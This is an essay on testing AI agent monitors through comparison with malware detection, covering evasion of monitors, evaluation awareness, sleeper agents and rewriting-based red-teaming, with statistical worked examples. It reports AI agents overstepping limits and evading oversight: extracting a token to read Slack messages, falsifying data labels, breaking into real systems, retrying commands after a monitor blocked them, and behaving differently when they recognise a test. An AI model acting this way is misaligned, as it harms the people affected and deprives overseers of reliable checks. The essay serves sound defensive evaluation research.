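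Retraining a malware detector changes the detector and leaves existing malware as it was. The operator can run the new version on a labelled collection and see whether recall has improved. Penalising a model's reasoning leaves the monitor as it was and changes the evidence that the monitor reads. The number of flags then becomes hard to interpret, because

flag rate = P(misconduct) × recall + P(no misconduct) × false positive rate

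Suppose a model cheats in 10 of every 100 runs, and a monitor flags eight of those runs and raises no false alarms, so its recall is 80%. After the model is trained against the monitor's verdicts, the monitor flags only four runs in 100. The model may now cheat in five runs, with recall still at 80%, or it may still cheat in ten, with recall down to 40%. Training rewards both outcomes equally, and they can't be distinguished by the flag count alone.

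Malware authors deliberately use this second route when they revise their code until public scanners stop flagging it. A developer who trains a model against its monitor can unintentionally set up much the same process, with far more attempts than a person could make by hand.

Developers can protect themselves by keeping some evidence out of training. Google could measure silent hacking because the solutions contained a sign of hacking that was separate from the reasoning. Tian and Rizoiu took a similar precaution. One group of their simulated accounts practised evasion against a reference detector before the contests began, and they did not evaluate that detector. For agents, this would mean testing with a monitor whose verdicts have never affected the model's training, or with a direct check of what the agent did.

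Agent monitors can also face drift when nobody is trying to evade them. Each time a developer replaces the model behind an agent, the monitor must judge trajectories from a model that may reason, write and fail differently. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), these tests indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A monitor's recall on an older model's runs may therefore overstate how well it works on the current model.

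Testers can also overlook a relevant change because they cannot yet measure it. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually able to control what it writes in its reasoning, which could make that reasoning less reliable as evidence. The benchmark that later revealed this ability did not exist when Google released the model.

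## Where does the comparison between malware and agents fail?

Some malware checks for signs of a sandbox when it starts, and does nothing harmful if it finds them. In *Evasive Intelligence*, the strongest published case for the comparison, Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents could learn to do much the same. They expect this when an agent works over many steps, can examine its surroundings with its tools, and is more likely to reach users if it appears safe. Such an agent has to infer only whether its actions have real consequences, and it has many clues, such as the wording of the request, the files around it and the timing of tool responses. A good test result would then be weak evidence of how the agent behaves in real use.

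In the *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*, which covers 183,340 Windows programs, more than 40% of the malware from 2020 used at least one technique to detect or obstruct analysis, compared with about 30% in 2016. Most sandboxes use virtual machines, but checks for virtual machines became rarer over those years, probably because companies had moved so many servers to them that malware avoiding them would miss valuable targets. If agents do more of their real work in isolated environments like those that testers use, such environments may likewise become a less useful clue that an agent is being tested.

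Aonzo and colleagues recommend that testers first list what an agent can observe and what it could gain by behaving differently under test. Testers should then run the same tasks with different tool interfaces, logging and response times, and report the worst result. They can also give the agent realistic tools that block irreversible actions, and compare how it behaves with them and in an ordinary test. After release, they should repeat the audits at unpredictable times.

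The worst of several small samples often looks bad by chance, so reporting it needs some care. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 2% of runs under every set of conditions. If a tester tries ten sets with 50 runs each, there is a 56% chance that at least one set will show a rate of 6% or more. Rerunning the worst set with fresh samples would show whether the difference is real.

Aonzo and colleagues also advise treating an agent's attempts to probe its environment as a warning sign. But the malware study found that harmless programs commonly use four of the supposed evasion techniques. A coding agent has ordinary reasons to check the time or list the running processes, so probing alone is fairly weak evidence of evasion.

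*Evasive Intelligence* makes an argument without reporting new experiments. Its closest evidence is earlier work on "sleeper agents", models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave when the prompt contained a trigger, such as a different year. That work shows that a model can hide such behaviour during ordinary testing, but not that it would learn to do so without deliberate training.

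The argument also concerns a different problem from the one that rewriting tests address. An agent that recognises a test may behave harmlessly, and a monitor that passes its trajectory is then correct. A rewriting test keeps the harmful conduct and changes the record of it, so no agent is present to recognise the test. But the monitor is usually a language model too, and it might recognise an artificial record and judge it differently from a real one.

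### Do models recognise tests, and does it matter?

Current models can often tell test records from real ones when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 413 records from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where a record came from. The probability that a model rated a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing scores 0.5. In each of the three closed-source model families, the newest model did best.

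Some of this result may reflect the mix of records. About 76% of the test records were chats rather than agent runs, compared with 56% of the real ones, so a model that called every chat a test would score about 0.60. That leaves most of the result unexplained. Like a monitor, the models read finished records, but the study did not check whether recognising a test changes a monitor's verdict. Li and colleagues treat the models' scores as an upper bound on what models would notice without being asked.

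To estimate how often models recognise tests without being asked, researchers look at their written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in Apollo Research's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Given these rates and its short testing period, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

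The rates depend heavily on the material. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test less than 5% of the time in every condition. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), written for OpenAI, confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in only about 0.01% of a sample of the company's internal coding conversations. However, it also found that the rate at which OpenAI's o3 mentioned alignment tests while taking them rose from 2% to 20.6% during a stretch of training that was meant to improve its abilities and included no alignment tasks.

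These rates can miss cases where a model recognizes a test but doesn't write that down. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos 5 model's awareness of evaluations is significant and "not always verbalized". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that test prompts could be separated from deployment prompts by reading the internal activity of all six models it examined.

Evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about a test changed how often models took covert actions, and another that found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% between the settings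 compared.

OpenAI's own comparison is consistent with the weaker effects. In OpenAI's simulations of internal coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 53% fewer serious misconduct flags than Sol. After OpenAI removed the tasks on which either model had mentioned a test, the reduction was 57%, so stated awareness does not explain the improvement, though unstated awareness still could.

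Agents also differ from malware in what they do after recognising a test. Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind studied Gemini's reasoning in three sets of artificial scenarios. Gemini acted unethically less often when it believed the scenario was a safety test or a trap, but more often when it believed the scenario was a puzzle or a simulation without real consequences. The researchers did not show that these beliefs caused the behaviour. If the beliefs did cause it, a test could overstate an agent's misconduct as well as understate it, whereas malware that detects a sandbox usually makes itself look safer than it is.

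Malware that mistakes a real computer for a sandbox does no harm there, but an agent can cause harm by making the same mistake. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Claude models did so. Their instructions described a simulated environment without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the environment connected, and the models treated real organisations' systems as part of the exercise.

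### Six differences and their consequences

Each difference between malware and agents affects only some lessons from malware research, so the comparison can fail for one purpose and still be useful for another.

| Difference | Lesson it weakens | Lesson it strengthens | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write malware to do harm, while agents mostly do useful work | Assume that the subject is trying to evade detection | Compare faulty runs with clean ones | Aonzo and colleagues state the difference; the consequences are inferences |
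| A program is a fixed file, while an agent's run depends on chance and context | Run a sample once to see whether it works | Repeat runs and report rates | Inference, supported by OpenAI's published tests |
| Running malware often reveals its harm, while an agent's harm may depend on permission or intent | Let software check that a sample is still harmful | Define the harm before altering a sample | Aonzo and colleagues note that context matters; the consequences are inferences |
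| Malware authors can query public scanners, while an agent may never see its monitor's verdicts | Treat attacks that use many queries as realistic | State what the attacker can learn | Inference |
| Developers can retrain and restrict agents, but defenders can't do this to malware authors | Expect a contest with an independent opponent | Keep some evidence out of training | Inference |
| Confirmed malware is plentiful, while confirmed harmful agent runs are scarce | Test and retrain on recent real samples | Check that artificial samples are valid | Inference from published counts |

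Aonzo and colleagues accept that agents are not malicious by design, but argue that detection is similarly hard because many actions can be innocent or harmful. Uploading files to a cloud folder, for instance, could be theft or a backup. This is a good point about single actions, but the rest of an agent's run usually differs from malware's. In OpenAI's simulation, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. The investigation was legitimate, so a monitor had to pick out one bad step from otherwise useful work. Comparing the run with a clean parent tests whether a monitor can do this.

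Chance matters more for agents than for malware because an agent may fail in only a few of many runs of the same task. Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. At that rate, a tester would have an 84% chance of missing the problem in 100 runs, and would need about 1,760 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Small changes in the instructions also matter. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity challenges, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

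Malware also varies from run to run, so it differs from agents only in degree here. This variation matters less for testing a monitor than for testing an agent, because once an agent has finished a run, its trajectory is as fixed as a file, and a tester can give it to any number of monitors. Chance mainly affects whether the agent would ever have produced a particular rewritten run, which a tester can't determine by replaying the tool calls.

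Permission is a more serious obstacle. In the Slack example, OpenAI objected because the conversation contained no explicit permission to extract the token. Replay would show Astra reading the messages whether or not the user had given that permission, so somebody must also judge what the user allowed. Intent can be even harder to judge. OpenAI notes that when a model does poor work on safety research, its actions alone may not show whether it failed deliberately. A tester who rewrites such a run has no check for deliberate failure equivalent to checking whether ransomware still encrypts files.

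An agent can't learn from a monitor's verdicts during its run if the monitor doesn't reveal them. An attack that succeeds after hundreds of queries may therefore overstate what the agent could do alone, though it could still be realistic if a person controls the agent and can practise on a copy of the monitor. Some monitors do give feedback. When Auto-review, a model that checks certain commands in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, blocks a command, it notifies the agent and instructs it not to try anything similar. In a test that began just after such a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while Astra did not try in any run.

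Verdicts can also reach later models through training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that developers may turn misconduct they catch into new evaluations and then improve their models' scores on those evaluations. This could favour models that misbehave only when they correctly believe nobody is monitoring them. A tester therefore needs to ask both what the agent saw during the run and what the developer did with earlier verdicts.

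Control over the model is the developer's clearest advantage. In 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI (2026) then deactivated and encrypted the internal research model involved, and restricted researchers' access to it. (A developer loses much of this power after publishing a model's weights, because other people can keep and modify their own copies.)

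But retraining can create problems as well as fix them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's investigation, training may have unintentionally encouraged some of the conduct that led to the break-in. In one training run, agents became increasingly inclined to look for and exploit weaknesses in their environment. An AI developer therefore also has to check whether its own training is producing the misconduct.

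The scarcity of agent misconduct may be the hardest difference to work around. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received only 34 flags for conduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Anthropic found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems in a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity evaluations, and later found a fourth among transcripts that the scan had missed.

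A tester needs roughly 140 confirmed harmful runs to measure a recall of about 90% to within five percentage points. At Astra's rate, that would take more than 220,000 coding tasks, even if every flag were correct. The tester would also have to find the harmful runs without relying on the monitor under test, because the runs it flagged would include none of its misses.

Testers of agent monitors therefore have to make most of their harmful samples themselves, by planting faults, generating whole runs or rewriting existing ones. Malware researchers who doubt an artificial sample can compare it with thousands of real ones, but monitor testers usually have no such collection, so an invalid sample is more likely to distort their results and harder to notice.

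## Does automated red-teaming overstate or understate a monitor's robustness?

Automated red-teaming can do either. It tests a system with attacks that software, often a language model, generates and refines. Some flaws in such a test make a monitor look weaker than it is, others make it look stronger, and one test can contain both.

Whether a result is too high or too low also depends on what it is meant to estimate, which *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls the estimand. A monitor has at least two estimands. One is its miss rate on the unsafe runs that the deployed agent will produce, and the other is its worst-case miss rate against an attacker with stated knowledge and resources. The 7% miss rate from Apollo's tests of Claude Code's classifier is probably too high as an estimate of the deployment miss rate, given how malicious the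 attacks were. It may well be too low as an estimate of the worst case, because a more persistent attacker could evade the classifier more often.

The table shows the usual direction of each error.

| Flaw in the test | The monitor looks | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten runs lost their harm but count as misses | Too weak | Check every run for harm |
| Some original runs were never unsafe | Too weak | Check the originals too |
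| The tester has powers that no real agent has | Too weak | Report results for each level of access |
| The attacker is weak or does not adapt | Too strong | Use capable attackers who know the defence |
| The attacker tries few versions | Too strong | Report results for several budgets |
| Rewriting leaves marks that give runs away | Usually too strong | Rewrite safe runs as well |
| The harm check shares the monitor's blind spots | Too strong | Use replay or human reviewers |
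| The monitor also flags many safe runs | Too strong | Report the false positive rate |

### Why a monitor can look too weak

If a rewritten run is no longer unsafe, a monitor should pass it, but a test that doesn't check for this will count the pass as a miss. The best evidence on how large this error can be comes from jailbreak tests, where a language model usually judges whether an attack produced harmful output.

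In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, researchers ran five attack methods against four open-weight models and collected 6,642 outputs that one such judge had called harmful. Human reviewers rated only 1,437 of them (22%) as harmful. (The paper gives 22% as the harmless share, but its counts show that the two percentages are swapped.) One attack in the sample can try up to 10,000 versions of a request, which gives the judge many chances to be wrong, so the 22% is not the judge's precision in general. The reviewers also counted an output as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not work, so the share that could have helped someone do harm was probably lower than 22%.

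The researchers then multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision on that attack's outputs, much as Scano and colleagues corrected for broken apps. In one comparison, the attack with the highest success rate before this correction had the lowest after it. The judge's errors can therefore change how attacks rank, as well as how dangerous each one looks.

Using more judges did not solve the problem. On a balanced set of outputs, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. That result makes them look worse than they are, because every output in the set had already passed the first judge, which excluded easy cases such as plain refusals. But the judges tended to make the same mistakes. When all the others were wrong about an output, the remaining judge was usually wrong too, and on some requests they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer. Agreement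 among several models is therefore weak evidence that a rewritten run is still unsafe.

The original examples can also be harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier jailbreak study. That study's attacks had succeeded more than 80% of the time on requests about political activities. Of the ten requests in that category, they found one where complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven that were borderline and two that were harmless. A tester who rewrites agent trajectories will repeat this kind of mistake if the originals were wrongly labeled as harmful. Comparing each rewritten run with its original won't reveal the mistake, because both are harmless.

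Giving the attacker unrealistic powers is a different kind of flaw, because the runs may still be unsafe and the monitor may really have missed them. For example, an attack that relies on hundreds of the monitor's verdicts overstates the risk from an agent that never sees those verdicts, but not from a person who can practise on a copy of the monitor. The tester should keep the result but state which attacker it applies to.

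### Why a monitor can look too strong

Automated red-teaming can overstate a monitor's robustness if the attacking model is weak. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models and found that attacks succeeded much less often once the target was more capable than the attacker. They studied jailbreaks rather than attacks on monitors, but the same problem could easily arise if a developer tests a large monitor with a small rewriting model. A low miss rate might then mostly reflect the difference in ability, and it could rise when attackers get access to a stronger model.

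Even a capable attacker may do badly if it uses a standard method instead of adapting to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks defeated 12 published language-model defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. A tester may not have the resources to adapt to every defence, but can at least say which ones it did not adapt to. For example, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports only results from an attacker who knew the defence, and identifies the one defence that the researchers could not test adaptively within their budget.

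The number of attempts matters at least as much. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported an 89% success rate for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. The new method counted as successful if the best of 392 responses was harmful, while the older one had a single response per request. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding each time, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%:

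1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

So the two percentages answer different questions, and the gap between them doesn't show that the new method is better.

To see how much repetition alone could do, Chouldechova and colleagues gave one model the same 160 requests, unaltered, and took 50 responses to each. At least one response counted as harmful for 83% of the requests, compared with 31% in the original study, which took one response per request. The most successful of the 17 jailbreak methods in that study had reached 88%, although with a different judge. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that many of these requests were harmless, so the 83% is weak evidence of danger. It does show that a test allowing many attempts should be compared with a baseline allowing the same number.

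*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) also recommends testing unmodified requests with the same settings and number of responses as the attack. For an agent monitor, this would mean submitting the original unsafe run repeatedly, since a monitor's verdict can vary even on identical input. A monitor that flags a run 97% of the time has a 78% chance of passing it at least once in 50 submissions. A rewriting method that succeeds on 78% of such runs, using 50 versions of each, therefore does no better than submitting each original run 50 times.

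Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, found that the choice of method for generating test attacks can mislead people who evaluate monitors. This is partly because test runs are not produced as the deployed agent would produce them, and can carry artefacts, which are marks that the generation method leaves in the record. For example, a rewriting model may insert a phrase it uses often, or mention instructions that don't appear anywhere in the trajectory. Such artefacts can raise or lower the miss rate.

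Testing the monitor on rewritten safe runs can reveal this effect, as it can for a monitor trained on one model's rewrites. If a monitor flags 2% of ordinary safe runs but 30% of rewritten ones, it is probably also flagging some of the unsafe runs because they were rewritten. An agent hiding its own misconduct might not leave the marks that rewriting does, and the monitor would then catch fewer of its runs than the test suggests. The rewritten safe runs also need to be checked for harm, in case the rewriting model accidentally made some of them unsafe.

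Finally, the harm check can hide a monitor's mistakes if the two are too similar. Suppose the same language model acts as the monitor and decides whether each rewritten run is still unsafe. If it fails to detect that a command leaks data, it passes the run as the monitor and then removes it from the test as harmless, so the miss doesn't appear in the results. Jailbreak research has a similar problem with defences that filter a model's output, because a filter that resembles the judge can get a nearly perfect score while missing harmful outputs that the judge also misses.

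### A worked example

Suppose a tester rewrites 100 unsafe trajectories once each, and a monitor flags 60 of the rewrites and misses 40. The tester then replays all 100 rewrites and finds that 25 of the missed ones and 10 of the flagged ones are no longer unsafe.

| | Still unsafe | No longer unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Flagged | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

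Only the 65 runs in the first column test whether the monitor can catch unsafe conduct. It missed 15 of them, so

valid miss rate = 15 / (15 + 50) = 15/65 ≈ 23%

The unchecked figure of 40% made the monitor look much weaker than it was on these runs.

A tester short on time might check only the 40 missed runs, since those are the apparent failures. The tester would then remove 25 runs and report 15 misses in 75, or 20%. That is too low, because the 10 harmless runs that the monitor flagged would still count as catches. The error is smaller than if no runs were checked, but it understates the miss rate instead of overstating it. If checking every run would take too long, the tester can check a random sample of the missed runs and another of the flagged runs, then use each sample to estimate how many runs in its group are still unsafe.

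Multiplying the raw miss rate by the overall functional rate would not give the right figure here either. It gives 26% (0.40 × 0.65) as the share of all rewrites that are both unsafe and missed. The real share is 15%, because 63% of the missed runs were no longer harmful, compared with 17% of the flagged ones.

The monitor flagged 10 of the 35 harmless runs (29%), compared with 77% of the runs that remained unsafe. It was responding to the harm to some extent, but it also raised many false alarms. The comparison is rough because the two groups may differ in other ways, so a test also needs clean parents.

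So far, the example assumes that the harm check is always right. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for what happens when it isn't. If α is the true share of harmful cases, the share that a check reports as harmful is on average

reported share = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of harmful cases that the check recognises and FPR is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly accepts as harmful. They describe two systems that attacks really defeat 50% of the time, scored by a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The first appears to fail 46% of the time and the second 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on their outputs.

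Suppose the check in the worked example has the same error rates as that judge on the second system, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%. It would classify about 21 of the missed runs as unsafe (0.9 × 15 + 0.3 × 25) and about 48 of the flagged runs (0.9 × 50 + 0.3 × 10). The reported miss rate would then be 21/69, or 30%, instead of 23%.

Errors that depend on the monitor's verdict can push the result the other way. If the check shares the monitor's blind spots and wrongly dismisses 10 of the 15 real misses, but judges all the other runs correctly, the reported miss rate falls to 5/55, or 9%. The same 100 runs can give a miss rate of 40%, 30%, 23%, 20% or 9%, depending on how the tester checks them.

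### Why 23% is not an upper bound

The 23% comes from one rewriting model that made one attempt per run. Another attacker, or the same one with more attempts, might do better.

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) describes a successful attack as setting a lower bound on how bad the worst case is, and a proof as setting an upper bound. In the worked example, at least 15 of the 100 original runs have a version that is still unsafe and gets past the monitor, and without a proof the upper bound is still 100. The test doesn't show whether the other 85 have such a version, because the monitor caught the only valid version it saw for 50 of them, and the rewriting model never produced a valid version for the remaining 35.

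More attempts could raise the attacker's success rate a lot or not at all, as with repeated rewording. Suppose the attacker has ten valid versions of each run. If each version had an independent 23% chance of evading the monitor, the attacker would succeed on about 93% of runs, but if the monitor missed the same runs regardless of version, the rate would stay at 23%.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this difference in practice. When they made a model's responses more random, the average success rate for a single response stayed at about 20%, except at the most random settings, but the success rate for the best of 49 responses rose. The added randomness made some requests less likely to succeed but gave many others a small chance where they had almost none before. These changes hardly affected the average for a single response, but the small chances added up over 49 responses.

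*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) suggests reporting how many attempts an attacker would need to reach a chosen success rate, such as 90%. Two attackers with similar success on the first attempt can need very different numbers of attempts. The method predicts this number by fitting a curve to a smaller test, which saves computing but assumes the curve still holds for more attempts. If a monitor catches every version of some runs, the attacker may never reach 90%, even if the curve predicts otherwise.

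The 23% is a minimum for the worst case on these runs, but the miss rate in deployment could be lower. The agent might never hide its misconduct, or might hide it in ways the monitor easily catches. The deployment rate could also be higher than 23% if the agent's real misconduct differs from anything in the test, as happened with the early stops in Mohammadi's experiment.

### Two views on whether these tests can improve

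Computer scientists have studied attacks on machine learning for more than a decade. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that language models have made the problem harder in three ways.

Adversarial attacks are harder to define for language models than for image classifiers. In the classic image problem, an attacker could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range and succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label. Anyone could check both conditions. With language models, the attacker can usually write anything and succeeds if the model produces something "harmful", which has no formal definition. It is also unclear which attacks should count, because asking a model to repeat a harmful text can produce harmful output without revealing a new weakness.

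Strong attacks are also harder to find for text than for images. Text, like a program, changes in discrete steps, so an algorithm can't improve an attack as smoothly. Rando and colleagues cite evidence from 2024 that people still found better attacks than automated methods did. That gap may have narrowed, since Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable models are better attackers. Without a reliable way to find strong attacks, researchers can't easily tell whether a defence is good or just hasn't been attacked properly.

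Evaluation is harder for both reasons, and also because companies often update their models without announcing it, so a researcher who repeats a test a month later may be testing a different system. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models generally seem harder to attack, but they think worst-case robustness has barely improved.

Agent monitors are in some ways closer to the older, simpler problem. A monitor either flags a run or passes it, so nobody has to interpret its output. It is harder to decide whether the run is still unsafe and whether an agent could have produced it. Rando and colleagues describe a similar situation for prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in material that an agent reads. A tester can often measure success directly, such as by checking whether the agent sent an email, but realistic environments take a lot of resources to build.

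Schwinn and colleagues agree with most of this diagnosis but are more hopeful. They argue that researchers can make progress by choosing simpler objectives that they can measure and reproduce. A test might cover one narrow kind of harm that software can recognise, such as slurs, instead of combining toxicity, copyright and dangerous instructions in one score. Researchers could also train a model to withhold a key unless it receives a particular hidden input. They would then know that a successful attack exists, so a search that fails to find one must be too weak.

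A tester could apply the same idea to monitors by first planting a known weakness in a practice monitor and seeing whether the attacker finds it. If the attacker fails, a low miss rate on the real monitor is very little evidence that it is robust. Schwinn and colleagues also recommend checking that attacks do better with more computing power. If a larger computing budget leads to fewer misses, something is probably wrong with the search or the scoring.

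Simple tests can create false confidence. Some image classifiers that withstood small pixel changes failed when the colours or weather in the picture changed. Similarly, a monitor that reliably catches excessive refunds at a simulated support desk may be poor at catching sabotage in a large codebase.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Rando and colleagues also recommend narrow, well-defined problems for researchers who want to understand attacks and defences scientifically. They consider vaguer problems worthwhile for showing that a real system has a serious weakness, because a convincing example can do that without an exact success rate. For agent monitors, it seems sensible to use narrow tests with measurable harm to compare two monitors and open-ended searches to find failures that nobody anticipated, and to keep the two sets of results separate.

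### What a report should state

Readers can't correct for these errors unless the tester reports how the test worked. Six kinds of information matter most.

| Item | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Validity checks | The definition of harm, who or what applied it, and the results for both missed and flagged runs |
| Attacker knowledge and budget | What the attacker knew about the monitor, which verdicts it saw, and how many versions it tried |
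| False positive rate | The share of ordinary safe runs flagged at the same threshold |
| Clean controls | Results on clean parents and on safe runs that the same model rewrote |
| Held-out attack sources | Results for rewriting models and methods that played no part in building or tuning the monitor |
| Uncertainty | Intervals that allow for related runs, and the variation between repeated verdicts |

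Red-teamers should also specify whether a success rate counts altered versions of a run or original runs. If a tester makes ten versions of each run, the share of original runs with at least one version that the monitor missed is often much higher than the share of all versions it missed. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends stating which rate is used and showing how the chance of at least one validated failure grows with the number of interactions.

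An attacker's budget includes the time and computation used to produce each version, as well as the number of versions. One attacker may generate a version in a single step, while another spends hours revising one with several models. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* found that changing the response budgets reversed the ranking of two attacks, and it notes that attacks given the same number of responses do not get the same amount of computation. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for such tests, records the queries, time and computation that each attack uses.

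The false positive rate affects how to read the worked example too. Catching 77% of the disguised unsafe runs might be quite good if the monitor flags 1% of ordinary safe runs, but not if it flags 40%.

Training on one kind of evasive sample may give little protection against others, so the tester should hold back at least one rewriting model when training the monitor, choosing its instructions and setting its threshold.

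For the 65 valid runs, 15 misses are compatible with a true miss rate from about 14% to 35%. Making ten versions of each run would give 650 results, but not 650 independent ones, because versions of the same run tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them were 0.5, the 650 results would be worth only about 118 independent ones:

650 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 118

The margin of error around 23% would then be about 8 percentage points, not the 3 points a simple calculation would give. Mohammadi allows for this in the paired results by resampling whole cases, since several faulty runs can share one clean parent. But Mohammadi calculates the intervals for invented promises as if the 50 runs were independent, although they contain only four different false sentences, and notes that these intervals therefore understate the uncertainty.

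Testers can also mislead themselves by choosing the harm definition, the threshold or the list of attackers after seeing the results. For a later round of tests, Mohammadi published the predictions and planned comparisons before running the monitors. Doing the same for a rewriting test would take little effort and would let readers tell which results the tester had planned to measure and which only seemed interesting afterwards.
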